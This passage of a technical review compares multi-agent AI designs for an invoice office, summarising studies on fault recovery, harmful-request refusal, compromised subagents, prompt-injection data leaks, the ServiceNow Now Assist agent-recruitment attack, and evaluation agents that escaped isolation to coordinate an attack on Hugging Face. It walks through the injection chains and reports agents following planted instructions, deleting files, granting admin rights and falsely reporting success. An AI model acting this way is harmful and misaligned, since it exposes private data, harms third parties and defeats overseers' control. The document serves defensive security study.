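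The failures in *ResMAS* are also independent, because the software decides separately for each agent whether to replace its answer. The experiment therefore excludes common-cause failures, and its scores for identical agents are closer to a best case than to a forecast. Zhou and colleagues leave agents with different models or capabilities to future work, so their results do not extend to Design B.

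### What reviewers recover

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of catching errors. The Challenger adds an instruction telling every agent to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message, corrects it if necessary and passes it on. The table gives results on the programming problems for Self-collaboration, a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| Condition | No reviewer | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
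|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder damaged with AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder damaged with AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the two recovered 96% of the loss from AutoTransform and 93% of the loss from AutoInject. The Challenger alone recovered more than 80% in both cases without adding an agent. Such a large recovery from a change of wording suggests that the tester could already find many of the errors, but its original instructions had not led it to look for them.

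However, the reviewers had favourable conditions. A HumanEval problem comes with everything needed to judge a solution, and the reviewers ran on the same kind of model as the coder, so they could have solved many of the problems themselves. Huang and colleagues did not test a reviewer that lacked the specialist's data. In Design B, only the records agent can tell that a supplier's bank account is out of date. Telling a reviewer without access to the records to be more sceptical will not help, and may make it reject good numbers too.

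Two other results from the same study show why an independent check matters. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, and when AutoInject introduced syntax errors instead of semantic errors, its score stayed at 75.6, almost as high as without any fault. The compiler's output doesn't depend on what the coder claims. Agents that only read the code were easier to mislead. A faulty agent could get agents in all six systems to accept code that was still wrong by adding a comment that it had fixed the bug.

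Xie and colleagues built a checker that does consult other sources. Their software splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through and sends contradictory ones back to the agent that wrote them. The lightest mode adds a warning label to unknown claims, while the strictest checks all of them with GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base the researchers prepared. The researchers tested the software in three frameworks with planted false claims, some disguised as official, and counted the runs that produced a usable result without the error.

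| Check | Usable results without the error | Tokens for each such result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim checker, lightest mode | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checker, strictest mode | 93% | 57,610 |

The strictest mode scored five points higher than the lightest but used 2.7 times as many tokens. Detecting errors made little difference without blocking them. When Xie and colleagues turned off the blocking of bad claims, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection. But blocking too broadly can also stop the work. AGrail, a rival method that judges whole messages, kept the error out of the final output in 79% of runs but produced a usable result in only 11%.

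In the invoice office, the company's own records serve as the knowledge base, so better checking means giving one more agent access to them. The company can limit what the checker learns by letting it ask only narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given account belongs to a given supplier.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system at the company Isotopes AI with more than 50 specialised agents. Some are critics that can veto a plan, a piece of code or a result and send it back. The company claims, based on 522 sessions, that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before a user sees them, with an overhead of 38.6%. The figures are the vendor's own and come from observing the system in use, without planted faults, so they could easily miss an error that no critic noticed and no user reported.

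### What standby agents recover

A reviewer that corrects other agents' bad work can't replace work that never arrives. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested this problem in *MA-Mesh* by stopping agents in the middle of a task. Their system attaches a small supervising program, called a proxy, to each agent. All messages pass through the proxies. Each proxy has other agents' outputs assessed against the requirements of those agents' roles, and asks for a new attempt if something is wrong. If an agent doesn't reply in time, or keeps failing the assessment, a separate meta-agent starts a replacement and gives it the failed agent's role.

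Lee and colleagues compared *MA-Mesh* with several systems, including one that used both Huang and colleagues' Challenger and their Inspector. All agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Each had a 30% chance of being stopped, and at least one was stopped in every run. The table gives the percentage of tests passed or questions answered correctly, averaged over three trials.

| Benchmark | *MA-Mesh*, healthy | *MA-Mesh*, agents stopped | Reviewers, healthy | Reviewers, agents stopped |
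|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs | 75.3 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 4.5 |
| Web applications | 59.7 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 5.7 |
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | 32.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 14.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.7 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 35.4 |

The reviewers did better when Lee and colleagues garbled some of the agents' output instead of stopping the agents, and the score on desktop programs then fell only to 47.4. A single agent scored zero on every benchmark when they stopped agents, because their rule required at least one affected agent in each run. These zeros don't show that a single agent will always fail, since a system with one agent has fewer chances for an agent to stop than a system with ten.

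*MA-Mesh* and the reviewer system also organised the work differently, so a fairer test is to add the replacement mechanism to an existing system. On desktop programs, stopping agents reduced MetaGPT's score from 70.5% to 7.4%. With the *MA-Mesh* proxies around the same workflow, it scored 66.9%. Lee and colleagues also removed parts of their own system and tested it on the web applications with stopped agents, garbled instructions and garbled outputs all at once. The full system scored 49.8%, the version without peer assessment 17.6%, and the version without replacement 4.1%. Replacement contributed more than peer assessment, but each worked much better with the other.

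Standby agents cost less than reviewing. Model calls for *MA-Mesh* cost $0.17 in total, about a third of it for the standby proxies, while the reviewer system cost $0.20, three quarters of it for reviewing. *MA-Mesh* also finished in 4.5 minutes rather than 8.3, partly because it runs some agents in parallel. However, Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail, and an office that adopts this design would depend on them instead of on each specialist.

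*MA-Mesh* makes specialists interchangeable when one of them fails. This is easy if the specialists run on the same model and differ mainly in their instructions. Lee and colleagues also tested tool failures on GAIA, where the affected agents received only a notice that the service was unavailable. *MA-Mesh* scored 27.9%, compared with 32.7% when everything worked. But the tools failed only for particular agents. If the bank's payment service is down for everyone, a replacement payments agent won't be able to use it either.

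If the payments agent fails, its replacement needs the bank credentials. Some part of the system must be able to issue them, and whatever controls that part can gain permission to make payments at any time, even when nothing has failed. The meta-agent would then hold concentrated privileges, as the orchestrator already does. The replacement also has to know what its predecessor had already done, or it may pay a supplier twice.

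## Experiments with harmful requests and compromised agents

The damaged agents in the fault-injection experiments made mistakes or stopped, but nobody was trying to gain from their failures. An office that handles money also has to expect deliberate misuse. An employee might tell the system to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Even if every employee is honest, an outsider might take control of one agent, for instance by sending an email that the inbox agent reads.

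The employee is entitled to give instructions, so the main safeguard against a harmful request is that some agent recognises the harm and refuses. When an outsider has taken control of an agent, safety depends mainly on the other agents, especially the orchestrator, not acting on that agent's reports.

### Harmful requests in three environments

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested how dividing work among agents affects a system's response to a user who openly asks for harm. They used three existing sets of tasks: 100 web browser tasks, such as fraud and phishing; 160 requests to write malicious software; and 44 desktop computer tasks, such as harassment and forging identity documents. They changed how the agents were organised but kept the tasks and scoring rules the same.

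The experiments compared 13 configurations. One was a single agent with every tool. Six had an orchestrator directing one to four subagents, two had four specialists and no orchestrator, and four let the agents see more of their own or each other's reasoning. The experiments used six models, but only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 ran in all three environments.

The specialists differed in their tools as well as their titles. In the browser, a team of four had one agent each for clicking, filling in forms, scrolling and opening pages. In the smaller teams, one agent held several of these tools. The desktop teams divided up the mouse, typing, keyboard shortcuts and scrolling. In code generation, the agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program, and their tools overlapped more because several of them kept the tool that runs Python.

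Each run ended in one of four outcomes:

- planning refusal, in which the system turned the task down before handing out any work;
- execution refusal, in which it refused after an agent had delegated work;
- harmful action, in which it took at least one harmful step without reaching the user's goal;
- harmful task, in which it did what the user asked.

The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed. An executor is a subagent that has all the tools and carries out the orchestrator's plan.

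| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one action at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
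| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

In the browser, adding an orchestrator and one executor made the system safer, but dividing the tools among specialists made it about three to four times as likely as a single agent to complete a harmful task. In code generation, most of the increase in harmful task completion came from delegation. An orchestrator directing a single executor one action at a time completed 25.0% of harmful tasks, and splitting the executor's tools between two specialists changed this by less than one percentage point.

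Comparing the specialists with the executor that takes one action at a time nearly isolates the effect of specialisation, because both work under an orchestrator and differ mainly in whether one agent has all the tools. In this comparison, specialisation did great harm in the browser and almost none in code.

The differences between two, three and four specialists are less certain. With 100 browser tasks, a gap of 11 points could be due to chance. The desktop results are weaker still, since the rise from 4.5% to 9.1% amounts to two tasks out of 44. Another source of uncertainty is that language models judged the outcomes. After two researchers corrected the errors they found, a spot check of a tenth of the remaining records still found discrepancies in 7% of those checked. The researchers corrected those too, but the unchecked records probably contain similar errors.

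### Why a divided system refuses less

Hagag and colleagues suggest that dividing a task hides its purpose. In one of their examples, a user asked for an email impersonating a supplier to obtain confidential details. The single agent refused. With four specialists, the orchestrator told the form-filling agent what to enter in each field and then told the clicking agent to send the message, and no agent objected. An agent told only to fill in an address field has no reason to refuse, because that is a routine action.

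The software enforces this narrow view by starting the specialist with an empty history each time the orchestrator calls it. The specialist sees only the orchestrator's instruction, unless the orchestrator pastes in the original request. The orchestrator concentrates on splitting up the work. As a result, according to Hagag and colleagues, no agent judges whether the whole task is safe.

The stages at which GPT-4o refused show how far this explanation goes.

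| Environment and arrangement | Refused in planning | Refused in execution | Some harmful action | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, one agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Browser, one executor, one action at a time | 82.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Browser, two specialists | 40.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Browser, four specialists | 45.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 |
| Code, one agent | 84.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
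| Code, one executor, one action at a time | 37.5 | 16.9 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Code, two specialists | 14.4 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Code, four specialists | 25.6 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Among tasks that had passed the planning stage, the two-agent browser team refused about 3% and the two-agent code-generation team refused about 42%. The code-generation team probably refused more because a request to write part of a malicious program is easier to recognise than a request to click a button, so specialists do refuse when the part of a task they see reveals enough of its purpose.

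But most of the change in the browser happened at the planning stage, where refusals fell from 75% to 40%. The orchestrator still reads the user's whole request, so it cannot have refused less because it saw only part of it. With a single executor, it refused between 82% and 94% of the same requests. When it had specialists, it was given different instructions, which were to manage a team and decide which member to call next. This may have led it to consider how to divide the task rather than whether to do it, but the experiment didn't vary the instructions separately.

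Missing context does not seem to be the whole reason the specialists refused less often. In one configuration, every agent could see the full history of what the others had done and thought. With four browser specialists, the rates of planning refusals (46%), execution refusals (2%) and completed harmful tasks (33%) were all nearly the same as before. In code generation, completed harmful tasks rose from 17.5% to 23.8%.

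Hagag and colleagues describe the hidden purpose as a likely mechanism, but they have not isolated it from other differences between the environments. They also gave the agents no safety instructions and did not test an agent that monitored the whole task. An operator that added either might get more refusals.

Suppose an employee in the invoice office wants to pay an invented supplier. In Design A, the employee would have to get the request past one agent, and that agent sees all of it. In Design B, the payments agent sees an account number and a sum, much like those of any genuine payment. Only the orchestrator sees the whole request, so the office depends on the orchestrator to refuse it.

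### Stronger models and systems without an orchestrator

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the architecture. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks each model completed.

| Model | One agent | One executor, one action at a time | Two specialists | Three specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
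| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 38 | 27 | 31 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 11 | 40 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 35 |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks in the browser, regardless of how its agents were organised. In code generation, it completed none in 11 of the 13 configurations and at most 1.2% in the other two. Specialisation had large effects only in GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B, which all have weaker safety training. An office using a model like GPT-5.4 would have much less reason to avoid specialised agents for this reason.

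Some results for GPT-5.4 were worse with multiple agents than with one. On the desktop, it completed 11.4% of harmful tasks as a single agent and 15.9% when an orchestrator handed a plan to one executor, a difference of only two tasks. In the browser, one arrangement with a detailed plan and a single executor completed only 3% of harmful tasks but took some harmful action in another 25%, compared with 3% when the model worked as a single agent. A harmful step can matter even if the system never reaches the user's goal, for example if it sends a payment but fails to send the cover letter.

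Hagag and colleagues also tested two arrangements without an orchestrator. In a chain, each of four specialists passes its result to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any specialist can ask any other for help. With GPT-4o in the browser, the share of harmful tasks completed fell from 31% with an orchestrator to 16% in a chain and 7% in a mesh. In code generation, the chain completed far more, at 42.5%, compared with 17.5% with an orchestrator and 20.6% in a mesh. This chain ran from design through coding to review and testing. Hagag and colleagues think this familiar order made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

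They attribute the browser mesh's good result to the fact that each agent can see the user's goal and refuse by itself. This suggests a compromise for the invoice office. Specialists would keep their separate permissions, but each would receive the original request along with its own part of the work. That would weaken the protection that checked values provide, because a specialist that reads the full request also reads any hostile text in it. Sharing the user's instructions but withholding suppliers' emails would avoid the conflict, as long as the software can distinguish between them.

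### Task performance and security

Hagag and colleagues also measured how well each system did legitimate work. On 42 harmless browser tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 92.9% as a single agent and on 95.2% to 97.6% with specialists. That is a difference of only one or two tasks, which is weak evidence that specialists are more capable. The results more strongly suggest that an operator who tested only performance would not have noticed that completed harmful tasks roughly tripled.

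In code generation, the order was different. The executor that took one action at a time completed the most legitimate tasks (70%), along with 25.0% of harmful ones. The system of three specialists was much less useful, completing 38% of legitimate tasks, but hardly more secure, completing 23.8% of harmful ones.

Hagag and colleagues conclude that a capability test gives no information about security. A rough calculation from their figures for the 13 configurations with GPT-4o shows a correlation between success on legitimate tasks and completion of harmful tasks of about 0.55 in the browser and −0.16 in code generation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Thirteen overlapping configurations are too few for a firm estimate. If anything, better performance in the browser went with more harm, so a company could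 be wrong to treat a good benchmark score as a sign of safety.

The link is weak partly because the two tests reward different behaviour. An agent that carries out every instruction scores well on legitimate tasks and badly on harmful ones, while an agent that fails at everything looks perfectly safe. GPT-4o succeeded on at most 2% of the legitimate desktop tasks, and the same lack of skill may partly explain its low completion rate on the harmful ones, although those were often simpler.

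### One risky subagent among four

When the user is honest and one agent is not, the other agents may have the information needed to stop it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied whether an orchestrator uses that information. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks based on 30 situations, such as a web page, stored memory or add-on package containing something harmful. The orchestrator works with four subagents. Three serve the user, while the fourth privately aims to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or gain more control.

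Eight models served as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi) provided the scaffolding. Together they formed 16 systems, which produced 27,826 valid runs. The orchestrator could not change files itself and, like the one in Design B, could act only through a subagent.

Mao and colleagues divide a subagent's power over a task, which they call operational authority, into four kinds.

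| Kind of authority | What the orchestrator decides | Example in the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Who receives the work | Which agent handles a disputed invoice |
| Verification | Who checks the work | Which agent compares the account number with the records |
| Adoption | Whose recommendation to follow | Whether to believe the agent that says "pay" or the one that says "wait" |
| Execution | Who may make the change | Which agent sends the money |

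The distinction helps because a subagent can do harm without holding all four kinds of authority. A risky subagent may make a bad recommendation that the orchestrator adopts and an honest subagent carries out. If it can only verify, it can still approve a payment it should have stopped.

The main measure is the failure rate among runs in which other evidence contradicted the risky subagent. A run counts as a failure if the orchestrator still followed the subagent's recommendation or let it carry out the work. The failure rate averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems. It ranged from 48.0% to 100% and was above half in 14 systems.

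The 72% covers only cases in which someone contradicted the risky subagent, and in many runs nobody did. A separate tally of failure types lists 760 runs, about 3% of the total, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. Much of the scoring depends on another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed with human experts on whether this failure had occurred in 92.7% of a sample of 96 runs.

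A system can fail this test often and still do little damage. With OpenCode, Kimi-K3 let the risky subagent keep control in 92.0% of the runs with contradicting evidence, yet it had the lowest score for harm remaining at the end, 12.6 out of 100. GPT-5.6-Sol let the subagent keep control in 48.6% of such runs and scored 20.5 for harm. Kimi-K3's low harm score may depend on what the risky subagent happened to recommend, so it may be a poor reason for an operator to prefer that model.

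### Safer answers that change little

One possible remedy is to consult more subagents. Mao and colleagues let the orchestrator choose how many to consult in some tasks and required it to consult all four in others, then compared the results. The table covers only tasks in which at least one subagent gave an unsafe answer.

| Result | Orchestrator chooses how many | All four consulted |
|---|---|---|
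| Orchestrator adopted an unsafe claim | 63.8% | 33.5% |
| Evidence contradicted the risky answer | 16.2% | 35.2% |
| Evidence supported the risky answer | 39.0% | 64.5% |
| The risk reached the final state | 28.6% | About 24% |

Consulting all four subagents nearly halved the adoption of unsafe claims but cut the spread of risk by only five points. The extra answers included more support for the risky recommendation as well as more objections to it. With all four consulted, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one answer recommended a dangerous action, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

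The reviewers that Huang and colleagues tested on programming problems did better, recovering most of the losses from one faulty agent. Huang and colleagues' Inspector could correct a message before other agents saw it, whereas a subagent in TrustFork can only give its opinion to an orchestrator that may ignore it. An extra opinion therefore protects the invoice office only if it can delay a payment.

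The risk spread much less often when the orchestrator changed course before the first action. When all four subagents had answered and contradicting evidence arrived, it spread in 13.4% of these tasks, compared with 56.5% when the orchestrator changed course after the first action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

When a subagent from the orchestrator's own model family supplied the contradicting evidence, the orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the evidence came from another family. This supports using a different model for the checker, which would also reduce errors with a shared cause. But the two groups differed in another way. The orchestrator had consulted the risky subagent first in 61.2% of the same-family cases and only 23.6% of the others, so it may have favoured the risky answer more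 from the start.

Labels also affected which subagents the orchestrator consulted. Each subagent had a true label, a false label or no label. The labels gave the subagent's model, its price tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The effect on execution was smaller, with the risky answer determining what was executed in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In Mao and colleagues' published examples, the models behind the labels sometimes changed along with the labels, which may account for part of the difference.

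In the experiments on role labels, changing an agent's title made little difference to the quality of its own work. The TrustFork results suggest that a label can still affect security, because it changes how much work and trust another agent gives the labelled agent. With Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures of vulnerability across the three programs, although the harm left at the end rose slightly in two of them. Proving that the labels were genuine raised that harm in all three, and a subagent with a genuine label can still have a harmful goal.

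### When the same subagent acts and checks

Mao and colleagues found 3,712 runs, about 13% of the total, in which a subagent that gave risky advice checked its own results. This defeats the purpose of checking, because a hostile subagent can report that all is well, and an honest one misled by planted text will probably judge the result by the same false belief that produced it.

Having a different subagent check the work is not enough if it has the same tools and reads the same text as the first. In one run, the user asked for a change to one file's access settings. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, had one subagent make the change, which it did correctly, and asked another to verify it. While checking, the second subagent followed a harmful instruction from a stored memory and made a configuration file writable by every user on the machine. It then reported that everything was in order, and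 the orchestrator accepted the report without looking at the configuration file.

In another run, a worker summarised a web page and also deleted a file because of an instruction hidden in the page. The checker read the same page, confirmed that the summary was correct, and carried out the same deletion. It checked only the work that the user had asked for.

Sometimes a checker takes no harmful action itself but checks the wrong thing. In one case, a subagent added a rule to a memory file that agents should skip permission checks for system folders. The subagent that verified the change confirmed that the rule's wording and position in the file were correct, but did not consider what the rule would do. The orchestrator later refused a request to show a file of encrypted passwords, but the rule stayed in memory for future sessions.

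These cases come from systems whose subagents differ in model and label but all have the tools the task needs. The subagents are interchangeable in permissions, so the orchestrator assigns the jobs of "worker" and "checker" through instructions alone. In a run on Pi, the orchestrator told a subagent to only read a list of contacts, but the subagent changed a phone number in it.

A checker for the invoice office therefore needs less access than the agent it checks. It should be able to read the company's records but not send money or edit files, and it should compare the payment with a source that the first agent could not have altered. Software outside the model has to enforce this separation of duty. With interchangeable agents, the company would have to remove permissions from one copy while it acts as the checker, which temporarily makes that copy a specialist.

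The scaffolding can also prevent a good check from having an effect. OpenCode showed the orchestrator a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks, Pi in 51.3% and OpenClaw in 20.0%, even when the program had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. In one OpenClaw run, a subagent began inspecting an add-on package, but its findings never reached the orchestrator because the model service had limited the number of requests. Meanwhile, another subagent installed the package. The orchestrator then confirmed that the files were in place and reported that the job had succeeded.

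### Private data that leaves despite access rules

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement much closer to Design B. An orchestrator receives questions from employees and directs two specialists. One looks things up in a database of staff records, and the other sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one that contains social security numbers. If the user has no right to private data, software prevents the database agent from reading the private table or finding out that it exists.

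The attacker has no such right but can place text in the public table, as a junior employee or a customer who files a complaint might. The attack then waits for somebody with full access to ask an ordinary question:

1. The database agent looks up the answer and reads the planted text.
2. It fetches the private numbers, which the software permits because of who the user is.
3. Its report leads the orchestrator to request an email.
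4. The email agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

No agent exceeds its permissions, but the planted text can exploit both permissions needed for the theft because the orchestrator acts on the database agent's output.

Naik and colleagues tried ten attack texts, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the database's layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A leak counted only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. The table shows how many questions it took, on average, to produce one leak, with ranges covering the three databases.

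| Model, used for all agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no leaks with the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Keeping the layout secret helped only a little, and larger databases were no safer. The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-4.1-mini leaked data on up to a quarter of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and often recognised the planted text as suspicious. All five models date from 2025 and are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to how a system built on current models would behave.

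The models' ordinary performance barely indicated these differences. Without an attack, every model answered at least 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1-mini, the easiest to exploit, answered 96% to 100% correctly.

A low leak rate can still be dangerous in a system that people use all day. Naik and colleagues calculate that a company of 100 people could lose private data within five days even if only one question in 500 caused a leak. They assume that each person has full access and asks one question a day, and that every question involves the planted text. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one leak in those five days is about 63%. Most companies would be exposed more slowly, since few of their staff can see private records.

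In a further test, Naik and colleagues gave different models to the orchestrator and the specialists. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the specialists, a leak took between 6 and 16 questions, not much better than GPT-4.1-mini alone. The weak database agent had reworded the planted instruction, which hid its source, so the orchestrator received what looked like a normal request from another agent. With the models swapped, four of the six conditions produced no leak, and the other two needed 84 and 250 questions.

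This matters for companies that want to save money by running specialists on cheap models under a strong orchestrator. In the invoice office, hostile text first reaches the agent that reads suppliers' emails, which may seem the best place to save because its job is the simplest. Even a strong orchestrator can judge only what that agent passes on.

### More agents and the same attack

Naik and colleagues also varied the number of agents. They tested the database agent alone, the same agent under an orchestrator, the basic system with an email agent, and a larger system with two more specialists for reports and calendars. The first two systems could not send email, so the attacker's goal was instead to copy the private data into the public table. Results are therefore directly comparable between the first two systems and between the last two, but not across all four. The table gives the number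 of questions per leak when the attacker did not know the layout, for the smallest, middle and largest database, in that order.

| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator | With an email agent as well | With two further specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of the attack | Copy to public table | Copy to public table | Send by email | Send by email |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12, 25, 42 | 8, 10, 13 | 7, 7, 13 | 6, 6, 12 |
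| GPT-4.1 | 167, 250, 167 | 42, 46, 63 | 42, 34, 56 | 56, 28, 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23, 30, 39 | 24, 41, 62 | 18, 20, 14 | 46, 42, 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 78, 450, 500 | None | None |

Adding an orchestrator made leaks two to five times as frequent with GPT-4.1, more frequent with GPT-4.1-mini, and slightly less frequent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two extra specialists, which played no part in the theft, made Gemini 2.5 Flash safer and had little consistent effect on the other two models. As in the tests of harmful requests, the effect of the architecture depended on the model.

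Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the basic system but leaked data when the goal was to copy it inside the company. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training covers suspicious email addresses better than odd changes to a database. A model's perfect record against one kind of theft is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another. The invoice office would have to test for false payments and changed bank details separately from stolen records.

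### Comparing copies with specialists

The three experiments address different parts of the choice between interchangeable and specialised agents. Hagag and colleagues come closest to changing only the division of tools, but in their tests the harm comes from the user and no agent is compromised. Mao and colleagues compromise one agent and can follow the orchestrator's decisions step by step. However, their subagents all have the tools for the job, so the results cannot show how much damage narrower permissions would have prevented.

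Naik and colleagues divided permissions properly and enforced an access rule in software. They showed that this division does not protect private data if the specialists exchange free text through an orchestrator. They did not test a single agent that can both read the records and send email, as each copy in Design A can. Such an agent would probably leak at least as often, since hostile text would have to mislead only one agent, but their figures on added orchestrators show that such guesses can be wrong.

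None of these studies tests the same injection on both a group of interchangeable agents and a group of specialised ones. A suitable experiment would use one model throughout, send the same hostile emails to Design A and Design B, and measure how much money and data each office lost. It would also need a version of Design B in which the specialists return only checked values, because the theory of reachable permissions predicts that this version will differ most from the others.

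*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports attacks on a system of six specialised agents. Injections that passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, and those that spread from one compromised agent to the whole system succeeded 28% of the time. Nobody ran the same attacks on six interchangeable agents, so these rates don't show which design is safer.

The concern with copies is that a text that captures one will capture the rest. In small tests of agents in a group chat, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work on others. In a separate test on a root agent with subagents, a request made once failed in all five trials, but it succeeded in three of five when the attacker could repeat it up to 15 times. Five trials are very few, but the result fits the earlier calculation that repeating an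 unlikely attack raises the chance that it works at least once. An attacker can send Design A as many emails as the inbox will accept, and it doesn't matter which copy reads the one that works.

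## Vulnerabilities and incidents in deployed systems

Researchers built the systems in these attack experiments themselves. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported a similar attack on Now Assist, which adds AI agents to the ServiceNow software that companies already use for office work such as help-desk requests. AppOmni, which sells security software, had found that one Now Assist agent could recruit another to steal data.

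### How a ticket reader recruited a record editor

A Now Assist agent that cannot finish a task alone can find another agent to help, even if no workflow links the two. According to AppOmni, this depends on three conditions, all of which the default settings met:

- The language model must support "agent discovery", as both of the models on offer did.
- The agents must belong to the same team. Agents that a company deploys to the same chat assistant join one team automatically.
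- The agent that helps must be discoverable. Now Assist marks each agent as discoverable when the company publishes it.

One background program then manages the task and delegates parts of it, and another searches the team for the most suitable agent. AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't know these programs exist.

With these defaults, one agent can direct another without anyone at the company having to approve that specific pairing. A team of n discoverable agents has n(n − 1) ordered pairs in which one agent could recruit the other, which is 20 pairs for five agents and 90 for ten. Each agent can reach the permissions of the whole team.

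Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, on a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and sorts support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. To play the attacker, Costello created an ordinary user who could write tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in the description of that user's ticket. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent followed the instruction and had the second agent copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

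ServiceNow's access rules barred the ordinary user from the confidential ticket, but they didn't stop the agents. Unless a company configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction. Here the administrator started it and was allowed to read the ticket, so the agents became confused deputies for whoever had written the text. This default stops ordinary users from asking an agent for records they may not see, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who leaves text for someone with more privileges to find.

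The two agents were specialised by tool, but both used the same person's access to data. Because one agent could get the other to act for it, dividing the tools gave no more protection against this attack than giving both sets to a single agent.

In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Because agents run with their user's privileges, any agent the attacker starts afterwards can run with an administrator's rights, even if it had no part in the attack.

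ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. AppOmni agrees that the attack exploits settings rather than a bug, so the companies mainly disagree about whether the defaults are acceptable. AppOmni sells AgentGuard, a monitoring product advertised in the same article, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. But its account is specific enough for customers to check their own settings.

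The attack worked only when the tools could run without a person's approval. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for tools that edit records or send email, and separating agents into teams. It gives no success rate for the attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case involved agents that were nearly copies of each other. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

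The evaluation organisation METR, working with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running in an internal test rather than a product in use, but the attack harmed Hugging Face.

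METR's report and the technical report by OpenAI show how similar the agents were, though they leave some questions open.

| Feature | Did the agents share it? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Almost all did | About 95% of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task | Same kind | All or nearly all had ExploitGym tasks, and some had exactly the same one |
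| Tools | Not settled | The environment offered a command line, Python, a browser and package installation, but settings could vary |
| Login for the package store | Many did until early July | OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July, before the attack |
| Budget | No | Some agents could work for much longer than others |

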